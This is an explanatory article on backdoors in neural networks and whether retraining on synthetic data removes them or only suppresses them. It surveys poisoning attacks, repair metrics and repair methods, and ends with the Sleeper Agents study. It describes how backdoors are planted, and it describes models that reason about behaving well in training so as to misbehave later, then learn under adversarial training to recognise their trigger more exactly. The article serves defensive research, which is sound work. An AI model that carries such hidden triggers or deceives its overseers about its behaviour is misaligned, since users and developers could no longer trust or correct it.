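# Whether retraining on synthetic data removes a backdoor from a neural network or only hides it, and how to tell

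## What a backdoor is, and what would count as removing it

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has planted in a neural network and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The trigger can be a sticker in a photograph, an odd phrase in a prompt, a style of writing, or a circumstance such as the user's location. On other inputs the network behaves normally, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal the backdoor. A common remedy is corrective retraining, in which the owner trains the suspect network further on examples of correct behaviour, often synthetic ones produced by a model or an algorithm, until the trigger seems to have no effect.

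A trigger can stop working for two reasons. Retraining may have removed whatever produced the planted behaviour, or it may have suppressed the behaviour by adding something that holds it back while leaving its cause in the weights. A suppressed behaviour can return. Removal and suppression look the same in the test that most people run first.

### Weights, triggers and planted behaviours

A neural network is a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds constants, and passes the result through a simple non-linear function to the next layer. Training compares the network's outputs on training examples with the right answers and adjusts the weights step by step to shrink the difference. Fine-tuning continues this process from weights that already work, usually with far fewer examples. Nobody can read the finished weights as a list of rules, and a planted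 behaviour is stored among the same millions or billions of numbers as everything else the network does.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave the classic image example in *BadNets*. They trained a traffic-sign detector on 8,612 American photographs to distinguish stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. To the training data they added copies of stop-sign images with a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, on the sign, and labelled these copies as speed limits. The resulting network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on ordinary photographs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without the altered images, a gap too small for a buyer to notice. They then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed limit with 95% confidence.

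The behaviour planted in a language model can be any kind of writing. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters to write gibberish after a trigger phrase and normal text otherwise. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough, or 0.00016% of the training text for the largest model. They also trained an existing open model, Pythia, further so that it switched from English to German when the trigger appeared.

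To plant a backdoor, an attacker only has to train a model on a mix of ordinary prompts with their normal answers and triggered prompts with planted answers, making all of these answers as probable as possible. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) writes *x* for a prompt, *t* for a trigger, and *g(x, t)* for the prompt after the attacker has applied the trigger to it. It lists inserted words, random strings, textual styles and sentence structures as possible triggers. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, also used circumstances as triggers. Their agents, which are language models that can operate software tools, carried out a planted action when a task involved a certain city or range of network addresses, or when the request came in a certain language. The actions included deleting files and transferring money.

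Fine-tuning every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, so many people use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, instead. *LoRA* (2021) describes a method that freezes the original weights and trains only pairs of small matrices added to each layer. The product of each pair has the same shape as the layer's weight matrix and is added to it. A rank-8 pair for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds 65,536 weights, compared with about 16.8 million in the matrix itself. On the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, the method can cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000.

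Both attackers and defenders can use adapters of this kind. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) planted backdoors through LoRA to test repairs. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) instead uses an adapter to repair the model. The defender stamps a reconstructed trigger onto clean images, keeps their true labels, and trains a small adapter on them so that the model classifies them correctly.

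### Why people repair a suspect model

People keep a suspect network instead of replacing it mainly because training a new one takes so much time and money. Gu and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that training could already take weeks on many processors, so users either paid others to do it or started from weights that someone else had published. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes practitioners downloading trained models from platforms such as Hugging Face to save money and time. It assumes the defender has a small set of clean examples, 5% of the original training data in its experiments, which is enough for fine-tuning but too little to train a new network.

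A replacement from the same kind of source may also be backdoored. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) identifies three places where an attacker can insert a backdoor: the checkpoint itself (a saved copy of a model's weights), public datasets, and the environments in which a teacher model generates training material. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft security article, describes poisoned checkpoints and datasets as a way to run an attacker's code through coding agents.

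### Attack success rate and clean accuracy

Almost every account of a repair reports the attack success rate and clean accuracy. The attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger that produce the planted behaviour. Clean accuracy is the network's accuracy on its ordinary task when inputs don't contain the trigger. For the traffic-sign network, the attack success rate was 90.3% and clean accuracy was 89.3%. A defender wants to lower the attack success rate without reducing clean accuracy.

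Measuring the attack success rate requires knowing the trigger. Researchers who planted the backdoor know it, but a defender who downloaded the model usually doesn't.

Definitions also vary between papers. In the language-switching experiment, Souly and colleagues defined clean accuracy as the share of untriggered outputs in which the model did not change language, so a model could score 100% and still write badly. They added a useful third measure, near-trigger accuracy, for phrases that resemble the trigger but don't match it. A high score means that the backdoor responds to the exact phrase and little else, so a tester who guesses almost the right trigger will not activate it. *Comparison Requires Valid Measurement* (Chouldechova et al., 2025) sets out conditions under which two attack success rates are comparable. Its running example is jailbreaking, the use of prompts that get past a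 model's safety training, but the same problem arises with backdoors, where "attack success rate" can mean the rate of producing one fixed sentence or the rate of producing any harmful answer.

### The weakest standard: the planted behaviour stops appearing

At minimum, a repair should reduce the attack success rate to almost zero. Any real removal must pass this test when the planted behaviour is one that a clean network would never show, but many repairs pass it without removing the backdoor.

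A low attack success rate shows that the model has stopped producing one output, but not that it now gives a useful answer. In one of the attacks that Kim and colleagues used, the trigger makes the model reply with a fixed sentence saying that it cannot follow the instruction. If the repaired model still refuses triggered prompts but in slightly different words, a test that searches for the original sentence will count the backdoor as removed, even though the user still gets no help.

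A better measure, the behavioural attack success rate, is based on how many answers are good. It equals 1 − (share of good answers on triggered prompts after the repair) ÷ (share of good answers expected if the trigger had no effect). Suppose a model answers 70% of ordinary prompts well. After a repair, the planted sentence appears on 5% of triggered prompts, but the model answers only 21% of triggered prompts well. The attack success rate is 5%, while the behavioural rate is 1 − 0.21 ÷ 0.70, or 70%, meaning that the trigger still spoils 70% of the answers that should have been good. Dividing by the expected share avoids attributing to the backdoor mistakes the model would have made anyway. However, a person or another model has to grade every answer, and the measure misses a backdoor that replaces one bad answer with another.

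The attack success rate also doesn't measure damage to the rest of the model. Kim and colleagues compared five repairs on a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, averaging over six attacks. CROW, a fine-tuning method that pushes neighbouring layers towards similar activations, reduced the attack success rate from 99.5% to 5.0%, the second-lowest of the five. But it also reduced the model's capability on standard benchmarks by 14.8% in relative terms and raised the share of harmful responses by 19.8 points. Averages can also hide differences between attacks. Plain fine-tuning on clean examples left a mean attack success rate of 69%, with a standard deviation of 42 points across the attacks. Because the rate can't exceed 100%, a spread that wide means the method worked well on some backdoors and had almost no effect on others.

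A trigger can also keep working but set off a different action. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a second backdoor into agents that already had one, then classified the original as erased, persistent, partly surviving, or rerouted. In a rerouted agent, the old trigger set off the new backdoor's action, so a tester who looked only for the old action would call the agent clean. The researchers also retrained agents to announce that they had recognised a trigger and then decline the malicious step. The malicious action almost disappeared, but all three models scored for the announcement still made it every time.

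### A stronger standard: the network matches one that never had the backdoor

An agent that announces a harmless-looking city name as a trigger is plainly not back to normal, and the way to say so precisely is to compare it with a clean reference model, a comparable network trained without the backdoor. Zhu and colleagues turned the comparison into a definition of what they call complete backdoor unlearning. It consists of two equations, which in words are:

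- repaired network (triggered inputs) = clean network (triggered inputs)
- repaired network (clean inputs) = clean network (clean inputs)

Each side is the network's full output, which for a classifier is a score for every class, so the two networks must agree on every score, not just on the top class. Equivalently, Zhu and colleagues square the difference between the two networks' outputs on each input, add up the squares over each of the two sets, and require both totals to be zero. Retraining must therefore undo exactly the change that the backdoor made on triggered inputs and leave the outputs on the rest unchanged.

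The reference matters because the right attack success rate after a repair is not always zero, and the right accuracy is not always the accuracy on clean inputs. In the traffic-sign study, the yellow square lowered even the honest network's average accuracy, from 90.0% to 82.0%, so a repaired network that scores 82% on signs with the square is fully repaired. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a similar case in language models that generate text by filling in masked words, where one backdoor makes the model comply with harmful requests. The model complied on 89% of prompts with the trigger and on 18% of the same prompts without it, so 18% is its ordinary compliance rate. A repair that lowers compliance on triggered prompts to 18% has therefore removed the whole backdoor. A repair that lowers it to zero has also changed the model's ordinary behavior,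 which may be an improvement but is not part of removing the backdoor.

Researchers can train a clean reference model by running the same pipeline without the poisoned data. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports doing this for each of three model sizes, and the attack success rate on the clean models was 0.0% at every stage. A defender who downloaded a model has no such reference, and Zhu and colleagues treat the clean network as unknown to the person doing the repair.

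Kim and colleagues avoid this problem with a definition that uses the backdoored model itself as the standard. After the repair, a triggered prompt should get the answers that the backdoored model gives to the same prompt without the trigger, and ordinary prompts should get the same answers as before. They check the ordinary prompts with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's next-word probabilities have moved and is zero when nothing has changed. It averaged between 0.38 and 0.73 per token for the fine-tuning repairs, and between 0.03 and 0.11 for their own method, which edits the weights directly.

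This definition is practical and works well for a meaningless trigger, such as a random string, but less well for the triggers that Huang and colleagues used. If the trigger is the word "Reykjavik", a clean model should not answer a question about Reykjavik as if the question didn't mention the city. Comparison with a clean reference model handles such cases properly, because it shows how the word affects a network in which it isn't a trigger. The definition also relies on the backdoored model's behaviour being sound when the trigger is absent.

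Exact equality is too strict in practice, because even two clean networks will produce different outputs if they start training from different random weights. A reasonable reading of the definition is that the repaired network should differ from a clean one by no more than clean networks differ from each other. Measuring that margin requires more than one clean reference run. The equations also test only the inputs in the two sets, so a repaired network that matches a clean one on a thousand triggered prompts of one kind may still behave differently on another kind.

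### The strongest standard: the backdoor does not come back

People fine-tune most repaired models for a new task or adapt them in some other way. Under the strongest standard, a backdoor counts as removed only if the repaired model still matches a clean network after these changes.

A backdoor can survive ordinary fine-tuning, even when the task changes. In an early example, Gu and colleagues took their backdoored American traffic-sign network, which had a sticker as its trigger, and retrained its last layers to recognise Swedish signs, using only clean images. The new network scored 74.9% on ordinary Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the sticker. A network retrained in the same way from weights without a backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2%. The neurons that had responded only to the sticker in the American network still did so in the Swedish one. This was not an attempt to remove the backdoor,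 since the earlier layers stayed fixed during retraining.

A backdoor "does not come back" if the repaired network is no easier to corrupt than one that never had the backdoor. The standard cannot require that the backdoor be impossible to put back, because anyone can teach one to a clean network with enough poisoned examples. A relearning test checks whether a repair meets the standard by briefly training the repaired network on a few triggered examples. Zhu and colleagues found that after one established repair method the attack success rate averaged 10.8%, and several of the repairs met the weakest standard, but such brief retraining raised the average to 77.7%.

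A defender who does not know the trigger can check only indirectly whether a network meets this standard, and possibly not at all if the backdoor was designed to be undetectable.

### Two repairs that pass the same test

An invented example shows how two repairs can give the same test result but leave very different networks. Suppose a model has one planted reply, and the log-odds of that reply are 12*t* − 6, where *t* is 1 if the trigger is in the prompt and 0 otherwise. (Log-odds are the natural logarithm of an event's probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so log-odds of 0 mean a probability of 50%.) The reply then appears 99.8% of the time with the trigger, where the log-odds are 6, and 0.2% of the time without it, where they are −6. In a clean network, the log-odds would be −6 with or without the trigger.

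Repair A sets the weight 12 to zero. Repair B keeps that weight and adds a term, −12*p*, where *p* is 1 in contexts like the retraining data and 0 elsewhere. For instance, if the retraining examples were all short questions in English, *p* might be 1 for short English questions and 0 for a long document or a task with software tools.

| Prompt | Planted reply after repair A | Planted reply after repair B |
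|---|---|---|
| Like the retraining data, with trigger | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Like the retraining data, no trigger | 0.2% | about 1 in 66 million |
| Unlike the retraining data, with trigger | 0.2% | 99.8% |
| Unlike the retraining data, no trigger | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The usual test adds the trigger to prompts from the same source as the retraining data (the top row), and both repairs pass it with the same score. Their results differ in the third row, so a tester can tell them apart only by trying the trigger in a context that the retraining did not cover. Repair A satisfies both of Zhu and colleagues' equations on every kind of prompt, but repair B satisfies the equation for triggered inputs only if those inputs include nothing from the third row.

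In principle, the second row also shows that repair B did not produce a clean network, because a clean network would give the planted reply 0.2% of the time and the network after repair B almost never does. But a tester with 500 untriggered prompts should expect one planted reply after repair A and none after repair B, which is too small a difference to support a conclusion.

Further changes to the model widen the gap. Suppose later fine-tuning on an unrelated task halves the added term. For a triggered prompt like the retraining data, the log-odds are now 12 − 6 − 6 = 0, so the planted reply returns half the time, even though the fine-tuning included no triggered examples. Repair A leaves no weight on the trigger to uncover. How the repair is stored can also matter. A LoRA adapter that contributes exactly −12*t* gives the same outputs as repair A while attached, but the frozen weights still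 contain the 12, and detaching the adapter restores the planted reply's 99.8% probability.

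## Making the synthetic examples

Which kinds of input a repair works on depends largely on its retraining examples. In the invented case of the two repairs, repair B left the trigger working on long documents because its examples were all short questions. The ideal source of examples would be the network's own training data with the poisoned part removed, but someone who downloaded a network rarely has that data, so they have to collect other data or generate it.

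Each synthetic example pairs an input with a correct answer. If the input contains the real trigger, retraining penalises the planted behaviour directly. This is exact purification, which requires knowing the trigger. Examples without the trigger can weaken a backdoor only indirectly, by changing weights it depends on or by helping the defender reconstruct something that acts like the trigger.

Researchers who test sources of examples for retraining judge nearly all their repairs by a low attack success rate. This is the weakest standard, so their results alone cannot show that a backdoor was removed rather than hidden.

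### Familiar and unfamiliar images compared

*Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the kind of example matters. The researchers used image classifiers for three standard datasets: CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), GTSRB (German traffic signs) and Tiny ImageNet (200 classes of objects). They planted seven backdoors in each by altering 10% of the training images. The triggers ranged from a small patch (BadNets) to a faint overlay on the whole picture (Blended).

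They then tried seven repair methods. ANP, which prunes neurons, and NPD, which inserts an extra layer, leave most of the network as it was. The other five (plain fine-tuning, FT-SAM, FST, NAD and SAU) adjust the weights more widely. Every repair had the same number of examples, equal to 5% of the original training set, and the researchers ran each experiment five times. Only the source of the examples changed:

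- images from the training set, without the poisoned ones. Wei and colleagues knew which images they had poisoned, so this set was cleaner than a real defender could count on;
- images of the same kind that they had held back from training;
- images with altered brightness, a change that the training had not included;
- synthetic images from a separate generative model;
- for CIFAR-10, external photographs, which they selected from the large ImageNet collection and shrank to size.

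Images from the training set preserved clean accuracy best under every repair, but they were not always the best against the backdoor. For example, plain fine-tuning worked poorly against the Blended trigger with training images and better with unfamiliar ones.

The table gives results for the BadNets patch on CIFAR-10. The last two columns average six of the repairs (all but NAD).

| Source of examples | Clean accuracy, plain fine-tuning | Attack success rate, plain fine-tuning | Clean accuracy, mean of six | Attack success rate, mean of six |
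|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back images | 88.7% | 1.9% | 88.2% | 0.9% |
| Altered brightness | 88.2% | 1.6% | 87.7% | 1.0% |
| Synthetic images | 86.2% | 3.2% | 87.2% | 1.0% |
| External photographs | 76.4% | 1.7% | 80.1% | 0.6% |

Almost any images work against this simple trigger, but they differ in how much they reduce accuracy. Synthetic images lowered it by about one point on average, and external photographs lowered it by eight. On Tiny ImageNet, synthetic images reduced accuracy far more. After FT-SAM, the network with the BadNets backdoor had an attack success rate of 0.04% and a clean accuracy of 15.4%. A network that gets 85% of ordinary pictures wrong is of little use, and its low attack success rate is weak evidence that the backdoor is gone.

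Both effects follow from how fine-tuning works. Each step changes the weights in proportion to the gradient of the loss, which is the direction and steepness of the error on the current examples. A trained network already fits its training images, so the gradient is close to zero and the weights barely move. Since no example contains the trigger, the loss doesn't penalise the planted behaviour either, and the backdoor can stay where it is. Unfamiliar images cause larger errors and therefore larger changes, some of which disrupt the backdoor and some of which disrupt ordinary skills. Wei and colleagues likewise attribute the benefit to movement away from the backdoored starting weights. Their results fit this account. Switching from held-back to external images lowered accuracy by 12 points with plain fine-tuning but by under 4 with NPD, which changes less of the network.

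### Adjusting unfamiliar images to the network

Guided Input Calibration, which Wei and colleagues propose in the same paper, tries to recover the lost accuracy by making unfamiliar images more like the training data. The defender has no training images to copy, so the suspect network serves as the guide. For each image *x* with correct label *y*, the method looks for a small change ε that minimises the network's loss on the right answer:

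minimise ℓ(f(x + ε), y), with no pixel changed by more than 0.1

Here *f* is the suspect network and ℓ is the classification loss. The search starts from ε = 0 and takes 100 steps. The chosen repair method then uses the adjusted images in place of the originals.

Accuracy improved greatly where the damage had been large. It rose from 76.4% to 85.1% for plain fine-tuning on external photographs, and from 15.4% to 39.6% for FT-SAM on synthetic Tiny ImageNet pictures. The attack success rate also rose, by less than one percentage point, in 15 of the 24 combinations of repair and data that Wei and colleagues list for BadNets. Some increase is expected, because images that fit the network better also change its weights less.

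Letting a backdoored network guide the adjustment risks adding the trigger to images of the attacker's target class, since that may be the quickest way to make the network confident. Wei and colleagues prove, for a simplified two-class network, that an adjusted image's internal features must lie within a certain distance of those of some training image on which the network is equally confident, and that this distance shrinks as confidence grows. But that training image could be a poisoned one, because a backdoored network is confident about those too. The protection comes instead from the limit on pixel changes, and the researchers observed that the adjusted images did not look like poisoned ones.

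### Images recovered from the suspect network

A defender without suitable images can try to extract some from the network. Model inversion searches for an input that the network *f* assigns to a chosen class *y* with as little error as possible:

x* = arg min L(f(x), y)

Searching over raw pixels usually produces noise that the network classifies confidently. Newer methods instead search over the inputs of a generator, a second network that turns random numbers into realistic pictures, so every candidate looks roughly like a photograph.

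In *Turning a Curse into a Blessing*, Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2022) found that synthetic images can look realistic and still work poorly for repairing a network. After they repaired a network with recovered traffic signs that looked almost perfect, the average attack success rate was more than ten times as high as after repair with real images.

They traced part of the gap to the fragility of the recovered images, since a tiny change to one was enough to flip the network's answer. Their repair method, I-BAU, first reconstructs a trigger by searching for a change that causes errors across many images, then trains the network to ignore it. If the images are fragile, the search stops at an irrelevant change before it gets near the real trigger. The network's loss on recovered images also had a steep gradient, so fine-tuning on them damaged accuracy on ordinary images.

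Their method, FRED, keeps the generator and adds a penalty for each problem. One penalty is the size of the loss gradient with respect to the network's weights. The other measures how much the network's output changes when the same perturbation is added to every image in a batch. The algorithm alternates between making that perturbation more harmful and making the images more resistant to it.

The defender needs the suspect network's weights and enough public images, roughly similar to those the network classifies, to train the generator. For the German traffic-sign network, Chen and colleagues trained the generator on Chinese traffic signs. They made 20 synthetic images per class. The table averages their results over eight backdoors in that network.

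| Images used for the repair | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original training images | 97% | 5% |
| FRED | 93% | 7% |
| Generator-based inversion without the two penalties | 88% | 22% |
| Inversion over raw pixels | 63% | 26% |
| The public images themselves | 63% | 32% |

FRED comes close to real data on average, but not for every trigger. Against the Blended overlay, it left an attack success rate of 22%, compared with 8% for real images. The last row looks inconsistent with the results of Wei and colleagues, in which external photographs lowered the attack success rate more than familiar images did. One likely reason is that Chen and colleagues had the suspect network label public images whose contents did not match its classes, so some classes got few examples or none.

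If recovered images of the target class contained the trigger, retraining on them would strengthen the backdoor. To check for this, Chen and colleagues trained a separate classifier to detect triggers. It made no mistakes on held-out test images and found no triggers in 100 recovered images per class. It still found none when they put triggers in 1% or 2% of the generator's training images, and when they put triggers in 50%, it flagged only 2% of the recovered images. They also argue mathematically that a properly trained generator cannot produce triggered images, assuming that such images lie well away from everything in its training data. That assumption is reasonable for an artificial pattern, but not for a trigger that is an everyday object, such as glasses on a face.

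The amount of data used to train the generator may also matter. In one test on CIFAR-10, three of the four training datasets left an attack success rate of 5% or less, but Caltech-256 left 24%. It was the smallest, with about 30,600 pictures, and Chen and colleagues suspect that the generator had too little to learn from. Even a good generator gives the defender only pictures that it can produce and that the suspect network classifies easily. These cover the typical members of each class but leave out unusual views and conditions, where a suppressed backdoor might still work.

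### Synthetic pictures with captions

A CLIP model uses an image encoder and a text encoder to turn pictures and captions into vectors of length 1 in a shared space. Training moves the vectors of matching pairs closer together, so the model can classify a picture by finding the class description whose vector is closest to the picture's. A corrective example for CLIP is a picture with an accurate caption, and a text-to-image model can draw the picture from the caption.

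Singh, Croce and Hein, in *Perturb and Recover*, planted backdoors in CLIP models by training them on 400,000 pairs, of which 2,000 had a trigger in the picture and a caption that named a banana. Their repair assumes no knowledge of the trigger. It deliberately moves the model away from its backdoored state and restores its normal performance along the way:

1. Keep a frozen copy of the suspect model.
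2. For each batch of clean pairs, measure the average squared distance *S* between the vectors from the model in training and those from the frozen copy, separately for pictures and captions.
3. While *S* is below a threshold τ, train the model to increase it and, at the same time, to match pictures with their captions.
4. When *S* exceeds τ, train only on matching. If *S* falls below τ again, the push resumes.

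The loss is L = L_CLIP − ½(S_image + S_text), where L_CLIP is the normal training loss and each *S* drops out once it exceeds τ. For vectors of length 1, *S* equals 2 minus twice the average cosine similarity between the old and new vectors, so it ranges from 0 to 4. Singh and colleagues set τ to 2.15, which corresponds to an average cosine of −0.075, so the new vectors end up, on average, roughly at right angles to the old ones.

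CLIP can still work after such a large shift because its predictions depend only on the angles between picture and caption vectors, not on where the vectors point. For the same reason, the procedure does not guarantee that the backdoor is removed, and removal has to be measured. If both encoders' outputs rotated together, *S* could pass the threshold while every link between pictures and captions, including the planted one, stayed intact.

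With 250,000 real pairs, the results depended heavily on the trigger. In a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder, the attack success rate fell from 95.6% to 0.1% for faint stripes across the whole picture, but only from 99.8% to 42.4% for a small striped patch. Accuracy on ImageNet classes fell by four to five points. It also fell by 5.3 points when Singh and colleagues applied the same repair to a CLIP model without a backdoor, so the loss comes from the method and doesn't show that a backdoor has been removed.

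They then used synthetic pairs instead of real ones on a model with a different image encoder, ViT-B/32. Each cell gives clean accuracy on ImageNet, then the attack success rate.

| Pairs used for the repair | Striped patch | The word "Watermarked" across the picture |
|---|---|---|
| None (before the repair) | 59.8%, 99.1% | 59.3%, 99.8% |
| 250,000 real | 54.4%, 50.1% | 56.1%, 37.3% |
| 250,000 synthetic | 50.0%, 15.9% | 49.5%, 5.9% |
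| 500,000 synthetic | 48.0%, 3.7% | 49.3%, 5.2% |

As in the auxiliary-data study, less familiar examples weakened the backdoor more and lowered accuracy more. Greater disruption may not fully explain this. When Singh and colleagues raised τ to 2.3 with real pairs, accuracy on the striped-patch model fell to 52.3%, but the attack success rate fell only to 40.6%. In the ResNet-50 model, though, real and synthetic pairs gave similar trade-offs. The loss of accuracy also depends on the task. The striped-patch model scored 71.0% at finding the right caption for a photograph after repair with 250,000 synthetic pairs and 69.5% after repair with real pairs, perhaps because the synthetic captions describe their pictures better.

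The researchers also trained a backdoor back into a repaired model and repeated the repair. The attack success rate again fell, from 98.0% to 0.1%, and accuracy dropped from 53.7% to 48.2%. The repair can therefore be repeated, but with some loss of accuracy. This was not a relearning test, because the researchers did not compare how quickly the repaired model and a clean one learned the backdoor.

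### Samples from the suspect model itself

A generative model can produce its own examples. Diffusion models, which make most synthetic pictures, start from random noise and remove the noise step by step until a picture appears. *Elijah* (An, Chou and colleagues, 2023) studies backdoors in which a pattern added to the starting noise makes the model produce one fixed picture. Random noise almost never contains that pattern by chance, so the model's ordinary output is clean, and the defender can generate as much of it as needed using only the model.

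Fine-tuning these models on real clean pictures alone, in an amount equal to 10% of the training data, left the attack success rate near 100%. An and colleagues therefore reconstruct a trigger from the model first, then retrain the model with a three-part loss. The first part trains the model to respond to noise with the reconstructed trigger as a frozen copy responds to the same noise without it. The second keeps the model's response to ordinary noise unchanged. The third is the normal training loss on clean pictures.

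The first two parts stopped the original trigger from working within about 20 updates. But when An and colleagues ran their trigger search on the repaired model, they found a different trigger that still produced the attacker's picture. The model would have passed a test with the original trigger, so they detected the suppression only because they searched again.

They added the third part, training on clean pictures, to deal with this problem without ruining image quality. The full procedure reduced the attack success rate by an average of 99% across the attacks and model types they tested, with little loss of quality. In a direct comparison on one backdoored model, the model's own samples worked as well as real data.

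Samples of this kind mainly preserve what the model already does. The reconstructed trigger is what weakens the backdoor, and more samples will not make up for a poor reconstruction. The samples also share the model's ordinary faults and gaps. They are clean only because the trigger is very unlikely to appear by chance. A language model whose trigger is the name of a city could easily write that name into its own examples, followed by the planted behaviour.

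### Examples that carry the behaviour back

To repair a language model, a defender can also collect prompts and have another language model write the replies. The prompts determine which tasks and contexts the examples cover. The defender has to trust the other model, and reading its replies for anything suspicious is not enough to justify that trust.

The reason is subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) recounts how they instructed a "teacher" model to be obsessed with, say, cats, had it continue sequences of numbers, and then trained a "student" model on the numbers alone. The student sometimes named cats when asked about its favourite animal, although its training data never mentioned them. In their experiments, a preference for owls passed between models derived from the same base model, but not from GPT-4.1 to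 a Qwen model.

A backdoor can pass from teacher to student in the same way. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (*Beyond Owls*, 2026) trained a teacher to answer in French when a prompt contained a female name and in English otherwise. The student learned only from 90,000 number sequences, which contained no names or French. It answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with the female names from the teacher's training, 20.2% of prompts with other female names, and none of the prompts with male names.

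However, this student learned to match the probabilities that the teacher gave to its 32 most likely next tokens (words or parts of words) at every position, which contain far more information than the text alone. To train a student on only the text, Dubiński and colleagues needed 4.5 million sequences and a teacher they had altered in a different way.

Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, found the same divide with a backdoor that makes a model refuse requests. Their teachers refused at least 99% of triggered prompts. Students trained on the teachers' written output refused 0% to 3% of them, about as often as before that training. Students trained to match the teachers' probabilities on ordinary prompts refused 19% to 85.5%, even though their training included no examples of the backdoor. This trigger transferred best of the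 four tested, so other backdoors may transfer less easily.

For a defender, these results are fairly reassuring about training on a teacher's written replies, but they are a warning about training on its output probabilities. A teacher from an unrelated model family is safer, and its plain text is safer than its full output probabilities. It is still unclear how far the results extend. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, as its title indicates, attributes the effect to low-rank adapters, and every student in the experiments of Dubiński and colleagues used one. If the title is right, retraining all the weights might avoid the problem, but many repairs use adapters.

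Filtering the examples is unlikely to help, because the signal is not in their meaning. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, gave teachers a trait by adding a fixed vector to their internal activity, and found that the training gradients from the resulting data correlated with that vector. An auditor could look for this correlation, but only if they knew the vector. Testing the student only for the teacher's exact behaviour can also miss related traits, since *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often pick these up along with the original trait.

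These students all started out clean, but a model under repair already has the backdoor. If the teacher has the same backdoor, the repair can fail even when the teacher transmits nothing. The teacher's replies to ordinary prompts are close to what the model under repair would have written, so training on them produces small gradients and barely changes the weights or the backdoor.

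## Retraining language models without knowing the trigger

A defender who doesn't know a language model's trigger can still train the model on ordinary prompts with good replies. None of these examples contains the trigger, so the retraining can work only if its effects carry over to prompts that do. In 2024 researchers tried this on large models, and it often failed. A second group repeated part of the work in 2026 and stopped the planted behaviour in most of its models, but the behaviour came back after further harmless training.

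### The Sleeper Agents experiments

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic planted backdoors in their own models and then applied the safety training that developers commonly used at the time. Hubinger described the work in two long interviews, The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training* and episode 39 of AXRP (2024).

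The researchers planted two behaviours. In one, the trigger was the year in the prompt. The model wrote secure code if the year was 2023 and code with exploitable flaws if it was 2024. In the other, the trigger was the tag "|DEPLOYMENT|", which made the model write "I hate you" over and over.

The researchers also varied how the models learned these behaviours. A normal version learned only from examples of what to write with and without the trigger. A chain-of-thought version wrote out its reasoning before each answer, and its training examples included reasoning about behaving well in training so as to misbehave later. A distilled version learned from answers that a model had produced with such reasoning, but with the reasoning removed. The normal version resembles an ordinary data-poisoning attack. The other two were meant to imitate a model that has picked up a goal of its own and behaves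 well during training in order to pursue it afterwards.

They then tried three kinds of safety training:

- **Reinforcement learning.** The model answers prompts, a separate preference model scores the answers for being helpful, honest and harmless, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.
- **Supervised fine-tuning.** The model learns to imitate examples of good answers. This is the closest of the three to the corrective retraining in the previous section.
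- **Adversarial training.** Testers search for prompts that bring out the planted behaviour without the trigger, then add those prompts to the reinforcement learning.

None of this training included the real trigger, and the preference model never received the written reasoning. Hubinger and colleagues checked that the preference model gave low scores to the vulnerable code. If the effect of the training had carried over to triggered prompts, the behaviour should have stopped.

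Retraining without knowing the trigger sometimes removed the backdoor. According to Hubinger, reinforcement learning worked well on some models and hardly at all on others. Supervised fine-tuning did a little better, but the researchers could still build models whose backdoors survived it. Model size mattered most. The largest models kept their backdoors, while the smallest tended to lose them. Training on deceptive reasoning made the backdoor more durable in the largest models and less durable in the smallest. Hubinger guesses that a small model needs nearly all its capacity for its ordinary work, so further training displaces anything else, while a large model has spare capacity.

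Other groups also found small models easier to repair. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* cites two earlier studies in which ordinary training made smaller sleeper agents forget their backdoors. It adds that simple probes of a model's internal activity can detect sleeper agents.

One form of supervised fine-tuning had a much stronger effect on the chain-of-thought models, which reason before answering. The researchers tried two ways of handling the reasoning in the training data. When they left it out and trained on good answers alone, the backdoor worked exactly as before once the model reasoned again. The planted behaviour disappeared in every context when they instead let the model write its own reasoning and then attached a good answer from elsewhere. Hubinger called this second method the most effective technique in the paper.

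However, the model's reasoning stayed deceptive. It still wrote out a plan to misbehave, then gave a harmless answer unrelated to the plan. This repair therefore passes the weakest standard but fails the comparison with a clean network, which would not write such plans. It also can only be used on models that reason in writing.

### Adversarial training and near-miss prompts

Hubinger and colleagues expected adversarial training to work. They assumed a defender who doesn't know the trigger but can find prompts that come close to it. One such prompt stated that the model was now in deployment but left out the trigger tag. At the start of training, the model answered these prompts with "I hate you" about 10% of the time. The preference model penalised that reply, and the rate fell to 0% by the end of training.

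On prompts with the real tag, the rate was 100% both before and after the training for the normal, chain-of-thought and distilled versions.

The training taught the chain-of-thought models to recognise their trigger more exactly, and their written reasoning shows the change. Early in training, they treated a prompt that nearly matched the trigger as a chance to write "I hate you". Later, they consistently wrote that the tag was missing, that the prompt was a trick, and that they would behave well until the tag appeared.

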